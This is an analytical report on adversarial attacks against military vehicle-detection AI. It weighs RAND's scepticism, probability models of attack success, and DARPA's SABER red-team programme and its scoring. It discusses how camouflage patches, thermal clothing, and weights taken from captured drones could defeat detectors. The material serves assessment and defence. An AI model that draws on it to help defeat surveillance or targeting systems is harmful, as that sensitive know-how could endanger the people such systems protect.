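To hide a vehicle, an attacker needs a pattern that suits the model in use. Its effect must survive changes in distance, angle, motion and weather. No operator may notice anything odd, and no other sensor or tracking software may find the vehicle anyway. The chance of all this is

P = P(K) · P(E | K) · P(O | K, E) · P(S | K, E, O)

where K means that the attacker knows enough about the model, E that the effect survives, O that no operator notices, and S that nothing else corrects the error. Each term after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If every term were 0.7, the attack would succeed about 24% of the time.

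Most laboratory studies measure only the second term, at short range and with full knowledge of the model, so a physical success rate of 80% or 90% is a poor guide to how often the whole chain would succeed. The terms also depend on the attacker's choices. A heat lamp requires little knowledge of the model but appears bright on the operator's screen, while clothing designed for two bands makes a second camera less likely to correct the error.

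### RAND's case for scepticism

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with ordinary cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Software would analyse all the data, and people would review only its detections. If an attack made the software miss a vehicle, even an alert reviewer would never see it.

The team first tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10's tiny colour photographs and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Without an attack, the network was 73% accurate.

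| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. But this attacker could change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the substitute model may have closely resembled the real one because the pictures were so uniform. In the Korean tests on thermal images, attacks lost most of their effect on a different detector. Keeping a military system's model secret may therefore protect it more than the table suggests.

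The team considered keeping several models in reserve and switching if an enemy stole the one in use. This defence backfired because splitting the training data among three models made each one weaker. Under the least informed attack, their accuracy was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

For the field trial, a drone filmed a Jeep driving through scrub and desert from heights of up to 120 metres. The team designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, each trained on a different set of aerial images. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when added digitally to the detectors' own test images. On the real Jeep, they sometimes made a detector draw two boxes instead of one, and above about 30 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues concluded that at realistic surveillance distances a patch might have to be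 as large as a football field, which would rule out using one on a moving vehicle.

That conclusion depends on the lens. A patch of width W at distance Z covers about

f · W / Z pixels

where f is the focal length in pixels. With an f of 1,500, a patch one metre wide covers 50 pixels at 30 metres but only 2.5 at 600 metres. A lens with 20 times the magnification would restore the 50 pixels. An army that wants to recognise vehicles from far away will use such lenses, and they may show the patch as clearly as they show the vehicle. RAND's argument is stronger for a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, because there is then little room for a pattern. The team accordingly recommends detectors that work at the smallest possible scale, or several detectors for different scales.

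The trial was also an imperfect test of the detectors. None had a "Jeep" class, two had not been trained on desert images, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker often has simpler options. In their audio tests, an adversarial attack lowered the accuracy of speaker-identification software from 82% to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56%. The adversarial attack came from work on speech transcription, a different task, so the comparison favours static. Still, an army that can hide a vehicle under a net or in a barn has little reason to optimise an adversarial patch for it.

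A defender who discovers an attack can also adapt. In simulated radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's mAP from 0.57 to 0.32. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 0.56. The researchers estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and that a software update can then reach the field within hours. The time needed to discover an attack is much harder to predict, since an attack that hides something raises no alarm.

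### How much do repeated looks help?

A drone rarely takes just one picture. If a detector has a chance p of finding a vehicle in each frame, and the frames are independent, its chance of finding the vehicle at least once in n frames is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If detection in each frame is independent, an attack that hides a vehicle in 80% of frames would not hide it for long. The detector would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of spotting the vehicle at least once in 10 frames.

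But misses tend to come in runs, because a patch stays on the vehicle. At 30 frames a second, ten frames last a third of a second, and a vehicle moving at 16 km/h travels about 1.5 metres in that time. A simple way to allow for these runs is to divide the ten frames into groups that succeed or fail together.

| Independent groups in ten frames | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 |
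| 5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

In the last row, all ten frames are effectively one look, and the other nine add nothing.

In a RAND report, Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack worked in 99% of frames, a moving vehicle would still be detected once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for tracking software to follow it. The calculation uses 30 frames per second and, according to a note in the report, assumes uncorrelated errors. If errors are correlated, the 30 detections in 100 seconds of video could all fall within a single second, leaving the vehicle undetected for the other 99. Most physical tests report only the share of frames in which the attack worked, so they don't show whether the detections were spread out or clustered.

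Checking a target from another direction, in another band or with a different model is more useful than taking another frame from the same camera. These checks are still not fully independent if the attacker has prepared for them, as with the thermal clothing that worked from every side.

Tracking software must also make use of its repeated observations of an object. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues recount the official investigation, which found that the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. With each change, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but its failure suggests that an attack could defeat a poorly designed tracker just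 by making it repeatedly reclassify an object. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

### The case for concern

RAND's assessment is from 2022, when Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor. The Tsinghua team's clothing has since fooled detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The tests were at close range, so they don't refute RAND's argument about distance, but they show that a second camera is less of an obstacle to attackers than it seemed in 2022.

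An attacker may not need to steal a model, because many infrared detectors are based on a few public networks, and a pattern designed against several detectors can also work on others. The attacker would know less about a military detector trained on secret data, though how much less is unknown.

An enemy could recover a detector's weights from captured equipment, such as a drone that runs the detector on board and crashes in enemy territory. Drones with the same software carry the same weights, so extracting them from one drone would be enough. Suppose each crash gave the enemy an independent 1% chance of extracting the weights. After 200 crashes, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Encryption could make extraction far less likely, and regular retraining would make stolen weights less useful.

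The attacker can also accept a high failure rate. If a cheap patch hides one vehicle in 20 and does no harm when it fails, an army with 40 vehicles might put it on all of them and expect two to go undetected, though the defender's loss would depend on which two. Zhang and colleagues accept that large patches could suit valuable targets that seldom move, although RAND's football field-sized patch seems impractical for a truck.

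None of this shows that the attacks would succeed in combat, but it does mean good results in ordinary trials offer little reassurance. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that testing a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves against an adversary.

### A lower detector score is not a lost mission

Researchers usually measure an attack by the fall in mean average precision (mAP), but a commander wants to know whether the mission would still succeed. A mission can succeed despite a large fall in mAP or fail after a small one.

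Suppose a drone searches an area with 100 enemy vehicles, one of which is an air-defence launcher. If an attack hides only the launcher, the share of vehicles the detector finds might fall from 90% to 89%. The launcher then shoots down the drone. Another attack might make the detector confuse tanks with armoured carriers and halve its mean average precision (mAP), but the operator would still see a box around each vehicle, look more closely and correct the label.

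Attacks can also reduce warning time. If a vehicle approaches at 16 km/h and an attack delays its first detection from 5,000 metres to 2,000, the crew loses more than 11 minutes of warning. mAP does not measure this loss, because it scores a late detection the same as an early one.

For a system that drives or flies itself, the detector's accuracy is even less closely tied to how the vehicle behaves. A vehicle with a working lidar may hardly slow down when its camera's detector fails. But an attack that creates a false obstacle could stop the vehicle even though the detector still finds every real object.

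### What SABER tests

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes earlier research as giving an upper bound on how well attacks might work. Most studies assume that the attacker has the model's weights and full control of its input. They seldom explain how an attacker would get that access, or test the attack under changing light, weather, distance and angle.

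The bound applies to each attack separately. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he also says that researchers have focused too much on the model itself. Shipp and colleagues made a similar point.

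SABER therefore aims to build a red team and let it attack systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Contractors supply the tools, other teams provide the vehicles, and a government team plans the exercises and measures the damage. The programme has two exercises:

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving vehicle crossing rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission |
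| Sensors DARPA expects | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed when driving itself | Share of missions completed |
| Planned months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

SABER's sensor list is provisional. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for bidders, lists the drone's thermal camera as optional. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed that the ground vehicles would have colour cameras and lidar, and that the drones would have colour and thermal cameras. DARPA replied only that the red team would have to consider several sensors. The programme may therefore produce evidence about thermal imaging, but thermal imaging isn't its focus.

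The same bidder expected the ground vehicles to come from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. If so, they are well past the laboratory stage, since DARPA has tested RACER's technology at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California.

The red team will work with four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box". DARPA doesn't define the last, but it presumably means the attacker can't even query the model. Comparing the damage at each level would answer RAND's question about how much an attacker's knowledge of the model matters, using real vehicles instead of tiny photographs. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, so it must obtain any access itself.

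A person will supervise the systems during the tests, and the red team's score will reflect any effect on that person's decisions as well as on the systems. DARPA also plans to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are.

### How SABER scores an attack

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. DARPA wants its score to be 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline in the later three. The score is

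ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle that slows from 10 metres per second to 6 has a P of 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights θ add up to 1 and reflect what matters in the exercise.

Since P, T and C are all in the denominator, a high score means a damaging, quick and cheap attack. With equal weights, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed (P = 0.5) and has a T and C of 0.2 each scores 3.3. One that almost stops the vehicle (P = 0.1) but has a T of 0.6 and a C of 0.5 scores only 2.5. Counting time and cost makes sense for a red team, because an enemy also has limited time and money.

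The score is less useful as a measure of danger. If P, T and C all start at 0.5, the red team can reach the 40% target by cutting time and cost by 43% each, without slowing the vehicle further. Judging how much an attack harms a mission would require P itself and the level of access at which the red team achieved it.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA states on its programme page, *SABER*, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The agency had planned to start work in November 2025, but it awarded the first known contract, worth $3,888,370, to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026). The contract database HigherGov (2026) lists 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028.

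DARPA wrote in its answers to bidders that SABER was for assessing vulnerabilities and not for defence, though the red team would share its findings with the teams that provide the vehicles. The award therefore helps defence only indirectly, although the trade press presented it as defensive work, as in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

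In March, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported that Lockheed Martin had joined with a $4.7 million contract. In May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Of the three, Kitware's work seems closest to the patches and clothing in the academic literature.

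If DARPA counts the programme's 24 months from BAE's start date, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise, which is more likely to involve thermal target detection, would follow from March to November 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests the schedule may have slipped.

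Even a completed exercise may produce few published figures, because participants in the field events need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The lack of published results therefore doesn't indicate whether the attacks have worked.
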